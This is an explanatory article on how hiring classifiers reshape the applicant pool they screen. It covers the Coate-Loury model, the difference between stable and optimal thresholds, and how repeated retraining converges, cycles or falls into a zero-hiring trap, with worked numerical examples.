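# Stable versus optimal hiring policies when a classifier changes the workers it screens

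## How does a hiring classifier change the workers it screens, and what are "stable" and "optimal" policies?

A hiring classifier is a rule, often a statistical model, for choosing which job applicants to hire. Employers build these rules from data on past applicants and judge them by how well they separate good workers from bad ones, which treats the applicant pool as fixed. But people decide whether to study, train or earn a credential partly based on their chances of getting the job. The classifier sets those chances, so changing the rule eventually changes the mix of people who apply.

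Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction: deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it has to perform on. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the name to the "performative utterance" in the philosophy of language, a sentence that performs an act when someone says it, such as "I apologize for my actions". Their everyday example is a navigation app that predicts a side road will be fastest, so many drivers take it and the road fills up.

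An employer can have the best possible classifier for its current applicants and still have a poor policy, because the classifier helped to shape those applicants. Suppose the employer finds that most applicants are unqualified and sets a very high bar. Few people can clear it, so few bother to train. Next year's applicants are again mostly unqualified, and the high bar is again the right response to them. A lower bar might have led more people to train and earned the employer more money, but the employer cannot tell this from its records of past applicants.

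A policy like the high bar is stable, meaning that it is the employer's best response to the population the policy itself produces. The optimal policy is the one that earns the highest profit after accounting for how workers respond to it. The two generally differ, and working out how requires a model of the workers.

### The Coate-Loury model

Economists were the first to study this feedback loop, while trying to explain discrimination. In the early 1970s they asked why an employer with no dislike of any group might still treat groups differently. One reason they found is that employers cannot observe productivity directly, so they rely on group averages. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) separates two explanations that later writers often cite together. Edmund Phelps, in 1972, took some difference between the groups as given from outside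 the model. In *The Theory of Discrimination*, a 1971 working paper that appeared in print in 1973, Arrow explained the difference as a result of the market itself. Workers choose whether to acquire skill, and employers' beliefs affect what skill is worth, so a pessimistic belief can be self-fulfilling.

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, turned Arrow's idea into a compact model that people still use. They wanted to know how two identical groups could end up unequally qualified, but the mechanism also works with a single group of workers. In their model, an employer assigns each worker to a demanding job or a simple one. Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, keep the same mathematics but treat the assignment as hiring and the employer's rule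 as a classifier.

Each worker is either qualified or unqualified, and the employer cannot see which. It sees only a noisy score x between 0 and 1, which might come from a test, an interview or a trial period. The score has density f₁(x) among qualified applicants and f₀(x) among unqualified ones. The main assumption is that the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x), which is how much more probable a score is for a qualified applicant than for an unqualified one, rises with x. Fang and Moro point out that this assumption loses no generality, because raw scores that violate it can be relabeled in the order of their likelihood ratios.

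Everyone starts out unqualified. Workers can become qualified, and Coate and Loury had in mind things like working hard in high school or learning good manners and work habits. This costs a worker an amount c, which varies between workers, and G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is at most c. A worker who is hired receives a wage w, qualified or not. Net of the wage, the employer gains p+ from a qualified hire, loses p− from an unqualified one, and gets nothing from an applicant it rejects. The wage is fixed, so the employer can choose only whom to hire.

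Take the employer's problem first. Suppose a share π of applicants is qualified. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an applicant with score x is qualified is

P(qualified | x) = π f₁(x) / [π f₁(x) + (1−π) f₀(x)].

Hiring this applicant pays if p+ times that probability is at least p− times its complement. Rearranged, the condition is

f₁(x)/f₀(x) ≥ [(1−π)/π] · (p−/p+).

The left side rises with x, so the best rule is to hire every applicant whose score is at or above a threshold θ. The right side falls as π rises, so an employer facing a better workforce sets a lower threshold. A mediocre score probably belongs to a qualified person who had a bad day if the pool is strong, but probably not if the pool is weak.

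Now the workers. Write TPR(θ), the true positive rate, for the share of qualified applicants whom the employer hires at threshold θ, and FPR(θ), the false positive rate, for the share of unqualified applicants whom it hires. A worker who qualifies can expect w·TPR(θ) − c. A worker who does not can expect w·FPR(θ), since some unqualified people get through. So a worker qualifies if

w · [TPR(θ) − FPR(θ)] > c.

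Call the term in brackets the incentive gap, D(θ). It is the rise in the chance of getting the job that a worker gains by becoming qualified. The worker's rule is then just w·D(θ) > c, and the share of workers who follow it through and qualify is

π(θ) = G(w·D(θ)).

Workers' incentive to train depends on how much qualifying raises their chance of being hired, not on their overall chance. An employer that hires 90% of qualified applicants and 85% of unqualified ones gives people almost no reason to train, because training adds only five percentage points to their chances.

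This explains why the qualification rate is low at both ends of the scale. At θ = 0 the employer hires everybody, so a qualification buys nothing. At θ = 1 it hires nobody, and a qualification again buys nothing. Somewhere in between, the incentive gap has a peak. One can find the peak by asking what happens when the employer raises the threshold by a hair. The people who lose out are those with scores right at the old threshold, and the gap changes at the rate

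D′(θ) = f₀(θ) − f₁(θ).

Raising the threshold widens the gap between qualified and unqualified workers' chances of being hired as long as scores at the threshold are more common among the unqualified, who then lose more from the increase. Above the score where the likelihood ratio equals one, those scores are more common among the qualified, so raising the threshold further mostly excludes people who did the training, and the gap shrinks. The gap has a single peak because the likelihood ratio rises with the score. Since G never decreases, π(θ) also rises and then falls.

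In this model, raising the hiring standard encourages more workers to acquire the skill up to the peak of the hump, and fewer beyond it. When the standard is too strict, people give up because the job is out of reach whatever they do. When it is too lenient, they make less effort because they are likely to be hired anyway. Coate and Loury were concerned about lenient standards, arguing that an employer that lowers its standard for a group to meet a hiring target can weaken that group's reasons to acquire the skill.

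### An example market

For example, suppose scores range from 0 to 1, with density 2x for qualified applicants and 2(1−x) for unqualified applicants. Qualified applicants then tend to score higher, but the two distributions overlap substantially. Suppose also that the cost of qualifying is uniformly distributed between 0 and some maximum M, and that p+ = p− = 1, so a bad hire costs the employer as much as a good hire earns.

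Integrating the two densities from θ up to 1 gives

TPR(θ) = 1 − θ²

FPR(θ) = (1 − θ)²

and subtracting one from the other gives

D(θ) = 2θ(1 − θ).

With uniform costs, G(c) = c/M, so the qualification rate is w·2θ(1−θ)/M. Collect the constants into one number, the response strength a = 2w/M, and this becomes

π(θ) = aθ(1 − θ).

The response strength a measures how strongly the wage motivates people to qualify, given what qualifying costs them. It should be at most 4, because θ(1−θ) reaches its maximum of one quarter at a threshold of one half. With a = 4, the whole workforce qualifies at that threshold, and with a larger a the formula would give shares above 100%.

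Suppose the job is worth $30,000 to a worker and the costs of qualifying run from nothing to $20,000. Then a = 3. At a threshold of 0.5, a qualified applicant gets the job with probability 0.75 and an unqualified one with probability 0.25, so qualifying is worth half of $30,000. Everyone whose cost is below $15,000 does it, which is three quarters of the workforce. Other thresholds look like this:

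| Threshold θ | TPR | FPR | Incentive gap D | Qualification rate π (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 produce equally unqualified workforces because the classifier accepts nearly everyone at 0.1 and rejects nearly everyone at 0.9, whether or not they are qualified.

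The likelihood ratio is x/(1−x), so with equal stakes the hiring condition is x/(1−x) ≥ (1−π)/π, which simplifies to x ≥ 1−π. The employer's best threshold for a workforce of quality π is therefore 1−π. For example, the employer should hire anyone who scores at least 0.25 if 75% of applicants are qualified, but require at least 0.73 if only 27% are.

The example satisfies the standard assumptions that Somerstep and colleagues make about the market, but it breaks a condition they add for their main theorems, that the likelihood ratio stay above some positive number at every score. In the example, the ratio falls to zero at the bottom of the scale, because only an unqualified worker can score exactly 0. The theorems do not automatically apply, so any claim about the example has to come from direct calculation.

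### Becoming qualified versus gaming the test

The workers in this model actually become qualified, and their scores improve as a result. Much of the machine-learning work on people who respond to classifiers makes a different assumption, so readers can easily carry over intuitions that do not apply here.

The older assumption is that people game the classifier. In strategic classification, as Moritz Hardt and colleagues set it up in the mid-2010s, a person sees the classifier and spends effort or money to alter the features it uses, without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. In the standard example, a spammer avoids certain words to get past the filter, but the message is still spam. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) opens its abstract with the hiring equivalent, an applicant who polishes a résumé for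 the screening software.

When applicants raise their scores without becoming better workers, an employer can sometimes correct for it by raising the bar. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) works out a case in which raising one's score has a constant cost per unit. Applicants slightly below the bar raise their scores just enough to reach it, and those too far below don't try. If the employer knows how far people are willing to raise their scores, it can raise the bar by that amount. The people who clear the new bar are then the same people who would have cleared the old one without gaming, so the classifier makes exactly as many errors as it did before. Applicants have spent money without changing who passes, and the share of good workers stays the same because the model assumes that gaming doesn't make anyone a better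 worker.

In the Coate-Loury market, the share of qualified workers changes through a mechanism that Somerstep and colleagues call "reverse causal". In most models that let people improve, a person changes a feature, for example by taking a course, and that may then change the outcome. Here the worker changes the outcome first, by becoming qualified, and the features follow, so the worker now draws a score from the qualified density f₁ instead of the unqualified density f₀. Workers can improve their chance of a high score only by becoming qualified.

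The models also differ in what they hold fixed, which matters for anyone using old data. Shrivastava and colleagues let people really improve, but they fix the probability of a good outcome given the features. An applicant with a certain record is therefore as likely to have a good outcome after the classifier is introduced as before, even though more people now have that record. The Coate-Loury model instead fixes the distribution of scores given qualification, so the probability that an applicant with a given score is qualified depends on how many applicants are qualified overall. In the example market, an applicant who scores 0.4 is qualified with probability two thirds if 75% of all applicants are qualified, and about one fifth if 27% are. A classifier trained on data from one hiring policy will therefore assign the wrong probability to that score under another.

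Real applicants both improve and manipulate their scores. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) lets them choose between the two, and the firm's threshold affects their choice. When improvement is easy enough, many unqualified people will still manipulate their scores to clear a low threshold. A firm that anticipates this sets a higher threshold, which leads most of them to improve because nothing else will get them hired. When improvement is difficult, raising the threshold mostly leads to more manipulation. The Coate-Loury formula suggests why gaming matters even for workers who would rather train. If unqualified people can easily fake a good score, FPR(θ) rises towards TPR(θ), the incentive gap narrows, and workers gain less from honest training. The basic model assumes that workers can't fake their scores, so it fits a supervised skills test much better than a pile of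 résumés.

### Stable and optimal policies

The terms "stable" and "optimal" come from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a paper first presented in 2020 that started the machine-learning literature on the subject. Its main device is the distribution map, a function that assigns to each model the distribution of data that results from deploying it. This map can be very complicated in general, but in the Coate-Loury market it is about as simple as possible. The two score densities never change, so a threshold changes the population only through the single number π(θ).

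The map takes only the current policy as input, so a threshold of 0.5 produces the same workforce whether the employer previously used 0.1 or 0.9. In a labour market, this assumes that workers have had time to adjust fully before the employer looks again, which is a considerable idealisation when adjusting means completing a degree or an apprenticeship.

To define the two kinds of policy one has to keep apart two things that a threshold does. It selects from a workforce, and it shapes one. So write the employer's profit per applicant as a function of the threshold and, separately, of the workforce:

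U(θ; π) = p+ · π · TPR(θ) − p− · (1−π) · FPR(θ).

Retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation, means choosing in each round the threshold that is best for the workforce left behind by the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ maximises U(θ; π(θₜ)) over all θ.

A stable policy θₛ is a fixed point of this procedure, which retraining may or may not approach:

θₛ maximises U(θ; π(θₛ)) over all θ.

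An optimal policy θₒ has the highest profit when each threshold meets the workforce that it would itself produce:

θₒ maximises U(θ; π(θ)) over all θ.

The last two lines differ by one subscript. In the definition of stability, the workforce stays fixed at π(θₛ) while the employer compares thresholds, whereas in the definition of optimality it changes with each threshold. No stable policy can earn more than the optimal one, because the optimal policy is the threshold that earns the most once the workforce has responded, and every stable policy is one of the thresholds it is compared with.

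In the example market with a = 3, an employer using a threshold of 0.5 finds that three quarters of applicants are qualified and earns a profit of 0.5 per applicant. An analyst now fits the best classifier to these data. With π = 0.75 the best threshold is 0.25, which would earn 0.5625 on the existing workforce. This calculation is correct, but after the employer adopts the new threshold, workers notice that the job has become easier to get without training. The qualification rate falls to 56% and the profit to 0.28, which is 44% less than the employer earned before the change.

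*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) divides the effect of changing a model into two parts. The learning effect is the change in performance on current data, and the steering effect is the change in performance that comes from shifting the population. Here the steering effect was a loss of 0.28, but ordinary model-building accounts only for the learning effect, which was a gain of 0.06.

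The example also shows that 0.5 is not a stable policy when a = 3, since the employer had reason to leave it. The policy θ = 1 is stable. The employer hires nobody, so nobody qualifies, and when nobody is qualified, hiring nobody is the employer's best choice. This zero-hiring point is always stable in the Coate-Loury model as long as no one can qualify without effort or expense. A stable policy is not necessarily a good one, since this one earns zero profit while the unstable threshold of 0.5 earned 0.5.

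An optimal policy can fail to be stable because it gives up some accuracy on the population it has in order to make that population more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads depends on both a visible feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the forecast. When the forecaster announces ½ + θX, the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX. The forecaster is scored by squared error. A stable forecast has to match the chance it brings about, which gives θ = μ/(1−ε). The optimal forecast is more extreme, with θ = μ/(1−2ε). Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1. The stable forecaster announces a 75% chance of heads, and the chance is 75%. The optimal forecaster announces 83%, but the chance is 77%, so anyone looking at the record of tosses would want to correct the forecast downwards. Yet the optimal forecast has a smaller average error than the stable one, because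 announcing a bolder number makes the coin less random.

An employer at an optimal threshold may also wrongly conclude from its own data that a different threshold would be better, because the data don't show how the change would affect the workforce.

A stable policy is therefore much easier to recognise than an optimal one. To check for stability, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, an employer can collect data under its current policy, find the best classifier for those data, and see whether it beats the one in use. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is a property of a single model, while optimality requires knowing how every other model would do on the population it would create. Current data don't describe those other populations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, in which "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs."

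Some machine learning researchers studied hiring this way before the vocabulary existed. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, argued that treating the problem as classification overlooks the labour market as a system of incentives. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, studied a decision rule that an institution keeps updating while individuals decide whether to invest in a good outcome. Somerstep and colleagues (2024) added a comparison between the policy that such updating can settle on and the policy the employer would choose if it anticipated the workers' response.

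### Who moves first

Both policies have older names in game theory. Hiring can be modeled as a game in which the employer picks a threshold and workers decide whether to qualify.

If neither side can commit before the other, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player would gain by deviating alone. A stable policy and its workforce form a Nash equilibrium because the employer's threshold is best given who has qualified, and each worker's decision is best given the threshold. Coate and Loury define the equilibria of their model as mutual best responses of this kind, so the economists who studied the model after 1993 were mostly studying stable policies, without using the term. Somerstep and colleagues note that this literature generally assumes that employers react to the workforce and do not try to anticipate it.

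If the employer can announce a threshold first and stick to it, the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses knowing that a follower will respond. Perdomo and colleagues show that in strategic classification this equilibrium coincides with the performative optimum. Somerstep and colleagues interpret the optimal hiring policy in the same way, with the firm as leader and the labour force as follower.

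The labels can be confusing because Kehrenberg and colleagues, in an appendix to their survey, call the optimal policy a "Nash equilibrium". This is right in one sense. When the employer moves first, the workforce's strategy specifies a response to every threshold the employer might pick, and the optimal threshold is a best response to that strategy. But in the simultaneous game, the workforce's strategy is a fixed share π of qualified people, and an employer at the optimal threshold will usually want to switch to a different one. For hiring, it is safer to keep "Nash" for the stable policy and "Stackelberg" for the optimal one.

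The games differ in whether the employer can commit to a threshold. Commitment requires that workers know the threshold before they decide whether to train, believe it will still hold when they apply, and care about this particular employer's threshold. Coate and Loury's market has many identical employers, and workers invest without knowing which of them will do the hiring, so one firm that changes its standard alone does not change anyone's incentives. Such a firm cannot act as a Stackelberg leader, however well it understands the game. The optimal policy is available only to an employer large enough for workers to train with it in mind, or to a group of employers acting together.

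## Where does repeated retraining settle?

Most employers hire some people, see how they turn out, and adjust their threshold, rather than announcing one years in advance and keeping to it. In the model, this adjustment is retraining. If retraining settles, it normally does so at a stable policy, because at any other threshold the employer's latest data would favour a change. But a market can have several stable policies, and retraining does not necessarily approach any particular one.

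### Stable policies as crossings of two curves

Recall that an employer facing a workforce with a share π qualified does best to hire everyone whose likelihood ratio is at least (1−π)p−/(πp+). At the best threshold the likelihood ratio exactly equals that number, which means that

p+ · π · f₁(θ) = p− · (1−π) · f₀(θ).

Solving for π gives the qualification rate at which a given threshold would be the right one:

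π = p− f₀(θ) / [p+ f₁(θ) + p− f₀(θ)].

The employer's curve shows the rate that would justify each threshold θ. It falls as θ rises because high thresholds suit workforces with few qualified workers. The workers' curve, π(θ) = G(w·D(θ)), is the hump from the previous section and shows the rate that each threshold produces. A threshold is stable where the two curves meet.

In the example market the employer's curve is the straight line π = 1−θ and the workers' curve is π = aθ(1−θ). They meet at θ = 1 and, if a is greater than 1, also at θ = 1/a. With a = 3, an employer that hires everyone scoring above one third gets a workforce that is two-thirds qualified, and one third is the best threshold for that workforce. (It is not the most profitable threshold, since 0.5 earns more.)

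The crossing at θ = 1 is the zero-hiring point. It exists for any wage, any stakes and any imperfect test, provided that nobody can qualify for free (G(0) = 0 in Somerstep and colleagues' notation).

Whether hiring nobody is stable can depend on the assumption G(0) = 0. Suppose instead that a few people are qualified anyway, because they picked up the skill at home or in an earlier job. If a very high score is strong enough evidence that a worker is qualified, the employer will want to hire the top scorers even though few workers in the pool are qualified, so hiring nobody is no longer stable.

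Liu and colleagues point out that there can be any number of stable policies beyond the zero-hiring point, depending on the distribution of workers' costs. If costs cluster around a few values, the qualification rate rises in steps as the incentive gap grows, and each step can add crossings.

### The zero-hiring trap

Which stable policies retraining approaches depends on how the workforce's qualification rate changes from one round to the next. In each round, the employer sees the current rate π and picks its best threshold, and the workers respond with a new rate, Φ(π). Stable policies correspond to the fixed points of Φ, the rates it leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining distance by roughly the slope of Φ, so retraining moves toward the fixed point if the slope is between −1 and 1 and away from it if the slope is outside that range. In performative prediction,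 every fixed point counts as stable, including those that retraining moves away from, but Liu and colleagues, who study the same map, call an equilibrium "stable" only if retraining reaches it from some range of starting points.

Whether zero hiring attracts depends first on how convincing the best possible score is. Suppose the likelihood ratio never exceeds some number L. Then even a perfect score cannot overcome a sufficiently bad opinion of the applicants. The employer hires nobody whenever

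π < p− / (p− + L·p+),

and in the next round nobody is qualified. A higher wage does not help, because workers gain nothing from qualifying for a job that no one gets.

A small change to the example market shows how this works. Let a = 3, but suppose that one test in five goes wrong and returns a random number between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio at a perfect score is now 9, so the employer hires nobody if fewer than 10% of applicants are qualified. Otherwise its best threshold is (0.9−π)/0.8, and the workers' response works out as

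Φ(π) = 3.75 · (0.9−π) · (π−0.1).

Apart from zero, this map has two fixed points, at qualification rates of about 16% and 58%. The slope at 58% is −0.6, so nearby rates converge to it. The slope at 16% is 2.6, so nearby rates move away from it, which makes it a tipping point. If 17% of workers are qualified at the start, the rate rises to 19%, 24%, 35% and 52% in the following rounds before settling near 58%. If 15% are qualified at the start, the rate falls to 14%, 12%, 5% and then zero.

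A workforce that starts out 85% qualified collapses too. So many applicants are qualified that the employer drops the threshold to 0.06. Hardly anyone then trains, and the next workforce is 14% qualified, which is below the tipping point.

Liu and colleagues prove the general version for tests with any number of features. Their proof relies on little more than the continuity of Φ and its values at the two extremes. Φ is zero when very few workers are qualified, because the employer rejects everyone, and when all workers are qualified, because the employer accepts everyone. If Φ(π) exceeds π anywhere in between, the curve must cross the line Φ(π) = π at least twice, so there are at least two equilibria with some hiring, in addition to the one with none.

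Real employers would find the trap harder to leave than the institution in the model does. Liu and colleagues assume that the institution knows its true and false positive rates, but note that in practice it learns whether people are qualified only after hiring them. An employer that hires nobody therefore stops collecting the data that could correct its pessimism.

Retraining leads to a much better outcome when the test is nearly perfect. With a perfect test, the best hiring rule does not depend on the workforce, so an employer that hires at all offers the full reward w for qualifying, and a share G(w) of workers qualify. Liu and colleagues show that this result approximately holds when the test makes few errors and the gain from a good hire equals the loss from a bad one. Suppose the test errs for at most 1% of qualified and 1% of unqualified workers, and the starting qualification rate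 is between 20% and 80%. Under mild conditions on costs, retraining then leads to a workforce at least as qualified as a perfect test would produce at a wage 5% lower.

### Convergence, cycles and chaos in the example market

In the original example market, the likelihood ratio is x/(1−x), which has no upper limit. No matter how few workers are qualified, someone with a score close enough to 1 is probably qualified, so the employer always hires a few people. If 1% of applicants are qualified, it hires those who score above 0.99. Whether those few jobs are enough for the qualified share to recover depends on the response strength a.

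The employer's best threshold is θ = 1−π. Substituting this into the workers' response gives

Φ(π) = aπ(1−π).

This is the logistic map, which biologists use as a simple model of animal populations and mathematicians use as a standard example of chaos. The table shows its successive values, starting from a workforce that is 20% qualified.

| Response strength a | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
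|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | falls to 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | settles at 0.50 |
| 2.8 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.62 | settles at 0.64 |
| 3.2 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.51 | alternates between 0.51 and 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.59 | never settles |

The slope of the map at zero is a. If a is at most 1, the wage is too low relative to the cost of training, and the workforce shrinks to zero from any starting point. If a is greater than 1, zero hiring is still a stable policy, but an employer with even a slightly qualified workforce moves away from it.

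The other fixed point is a qualification rate of 1−1/a, where the slope of the map is 2−a. Retraining converges to it when a is between 1 and 3, because the slope is then between −1 and 1. When a is between 2 and 3, the slope is negative, so the qualification rate overshoots the fixed point and approaches it from alternating sides. At exactly a = 3, the value in the previous section's table, retraining still converges, but very slowly. An employer that begins with a threshold of 0.5 sees qualification rates of 75%, 56%, 74% and 58%, and after a hundred rounds the rate is still about two percentage points from its limit of two thirds. If each round lasts as long as it takes people to train for a job, convergence is too slow for the employer to see the limit.

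Above a = 3, the swings no longer die out. With a = 3.2, the employer finds that 80% of its applicants are qualified and lowers its threshold to 0.20. Training now adds little to a worker's chances, so only 51% of the next workforce is qualified. The employer then raises its threshold to 0.49, which makes training worthwhile again. As a rises further, the cycle repeatedly doubles in length, and beyond about 3.57 the sequence is chaotic for most values of a. When it is chaotic, two employers that start with almost identical workforces end up with quite different ones after a few rounds.

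Oddly, stronger incentives can lower average qualification once the cycles begin. The long-run rate is 67% at a = 3, but the two halves of the cycle at a = 3.2 average 66%. Liu and colleagues ran into something similar in a simulation. They took the credit scores of about 300,000 Americans, treated them as if they were the scores in this kind of model, and varied the average cost of qualifying for one group with its own decision rule. Making qualification cheaper helped at first, but below a certain cost the group's final qualification rate fell, and at the lower cost they examined the group had entered a cycle. (They also find cycles that arise when one rule has to serve two groups.)

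These cycles occur only if the employer discards everything except its latest cohort and the whole workforce adjusts before the next round, so they are not a forecast for real labour markets. Somerstep and colleagues simulated a richer market, in which skill varies continuously, and found that reactive employers converged across the conditions they tried.

### When is convergence certain?

Perdomo and colleagues proved the standard theorem on when retraining converges. It applies to any model fitted by minimising a loss, which for an employer is negative profit, provided three conditions hold.

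The population must not react too strongly. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if changing the model by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε. In the theorem, this movement is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.

The loss must be smooth, meaning its slope can change no faster than β when the model or the data change.

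Finally, the loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some amount γ everywhere. A strongly curved loss has a sharply defined lowest point, and small changes in the data can move that point only slightly.

Write R(θ) for the model that the employer gets by retraining on the data that θ produces. Under these conditions, any two models θ and θ′ satisfy

|R(θ) − R(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) · |θ − θ′|.

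If ε is smaller than γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, and retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining is then a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting model. The theorem therefore guarantees a unique stable policy and a "linear rate" of convergence, meaning the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. With a factor of one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

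Perdomo and colleagues also show that no condition can simply be dropped:

- Without strong convexity, retraining can fail however weakly the population reacts. Let the model be a number θ between −1 and 1, let the outcome be y = εθ, and let the loss be proportional to yθ. If θ is positive then so is y, and the best reply is θ = −1. That makes y negative, and the best reply is θ = 1. Retraining jumps between the two ends for ever, although θ = 0 is stable.
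- Without smoothness, a loss with a sharp kink produces the same kind of jumping.
- If the population reacts too strongly, retraining can run off to infinity. Let the outcome be y = 1 + εθ and the loss be the squared error, for which γ/β = 1. The best reply to θ is then 1 + εθ. With ε = 1 the model grows by one each round and no stable point exists. With ε = 2 there is a stable point at −1, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts there.

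These examples show that retraining can fail outside the conditions, but it can also converge, as it does in the example market. If we treat the qualification rate as the data, the slope of the employer's loss is 2(θ + π − 1). This slope changes at a rate of 2 in both θ and π, so β and γ are both 2. The workers' response aθ(1−θ) has a slope of at most a, so ε = a. The condition ε < γ/β therefore becomes a < 1. But retraining also converges for every a from 1 to 3, and it converges very fast at a = 2.

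### Guaranteed convergence means zero hiring

The range a < 1 is also where the workforce disappears, for a reason that extends beyond this example. A map that contracts everywhere has only one fixed point, and in the Coate-Loury model with G(0) = 0, zero hiring is always a fixed point. So if the theorem applies to such a market, it guarantees convergence to a policy of hiring nobody.

Somerstep and colleagues call it a "desirable property" of low-wage markets that an employer that keeps retraining will eventually reach a stable policy. In Appendix D, they reason that the workers' response can be no steeper than the wage times a constant, so "if wages are low, ε will be small" and the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues applies. In the example market, their bound on the slope is exactly a. The reasoning is sound, but it leaves out that wages low enough to guarantee convergence by this argument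 are too low to sustain any qualified workforce.

The paper also has a theorem about low-wage markets with two stable policies, one of which is zero hiring. The retraining map cannot contract everywhere in such a market, because a contraction would bring the two policies closer together, whereas retraining leaves both unchanged. The theorem is consistent with the contraction argument because it requires the wage to be above a floor as well as below a ceiling. The floor ensures that the workers' hump-shaped curve rises above the employer's falling curve somewhere, which creates a second crossing. "Low-wage" therefore covers two kinds of market, those where the contraction argument works and those where a policy with some hiring can also be stable.

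If we drop the assumption that G(0) = 0, the retraining map can contract everywhere and still settle at a workforce with some qualified workers. Take the example market with a = 0.8, and suppose that a fifth of workers are qualified at no cost while the rest respond as before. The retraining map becomes Φ(π) = 0.2 + 0.64π(1−π). It contracts everywhere and settles at a workforce that is 34% qualified, with the employer hiring anyone who scores above 0.66. The richer market that Somerstep and colleagues simulate is similar, because its workers start with different levels of skill and some would be profitable hires without further training.

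Liu and colleagues remark that rational investment "typically leads to non-contractive dynamics". In the basic model, any market with a worthwhile stable policy must be non-contractive. Hiring therefore needs guarantees that hold outside the theorem's conditions, and two papers from 2026 deal with those.

### How hard is it to find a stable policy?

When retraining fails, there is probably no other efficient procedure that can find a stable policy in general. Let ρ = εβ/γ, so that the convergence theorem covers ρ < 1. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and they include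 finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

The problem becomes hard abruptly as ρ rises above 1, and how far above depends on the accuracy required. Finding a point that is stable to within 0.001 is already hard at a ρ of about 1.07, even with squared-error loss and a population that responds linearly. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for values of ρ much closer to 1.

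The proof takes any function T whose fixed points are hard to find and constructs a population for which retraining moves a model x to (1−λ)x + λT(x), where λ is small. Each retraining changes the model only slightly, so ρ is barely above 1. But a model is stable only if it is a fixed point of T, so any method for finding stable points would also find the fixed points of T. Each retraining reveals the value of T at a single point, and it follows, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that the number of retrainings needed to find a stable point can grow exponentially with the number of parameters in the model.

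This hardness result is less of a concern for hiring in the Coate-Loury model, because it requires either many dimensions or extreme precision, and a stable threshold is a single number, set where two curves cross. An employer can find one by bisection. It tries a threshold, waits for the workforce to respond, and compares the actual qualification rate with the rate that would justify the threshold. If the actual rate is higher, a stable threshold lies lower. At a = 4, where ordinary retraining is chaotic, an employer that starts at 0.5 and then tries 0.25 finds the stable policy on its second attempt.

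A more complicated classifier does not necessarily change this. Even if a hiring model has thousands of parameters, Φ is still a function from one number to one number as long as the model affects a single group of workers only through their qualification rate. The difficulty could return if workers acquired many different skills in response to the classifier, or if they also gamed its features. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether stable points are hard to find in ordinary strategic classification, though they suspect the problem may be easier there.

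### Retraining on all past data

There may also be no stable policy. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong about the outcome it produces, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. This happens because the population's response jumps when the forecast reaches one half. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common wherever people act on a prediction by comparing it with a cutoff, as when schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is low enough.

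In the hiring model, workers' response to the threshold is smooth if costs and scores are spread smoothly, but it jumps if many workers face the same cost. Suppose the job is worth $30,000 and training costs everyone $12,000. Everyone trains if the incentive gap is above 0.4, which in the example market means a threshold between about 0.28 and 0.72. Otherwise, no one trains. An employer that starts at 0.5 finds that all its applicants are qualified, so it hires everyone. Then no one trains, so it hires no one and stays at that policy. Hiring no one is the only stable policy in this market.

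If the employer retrains on all its past applicants instead of only the latest ones, its thresholds run 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.40 and gradually approach 0.28. Everyone trains in rounds when the threshold is slightly above 0.28, and nobody does when it is slightly below. About 72% of all applicants are qualified. On the pooled records, no single threshold would have done noticeably better than the ones the employer used.

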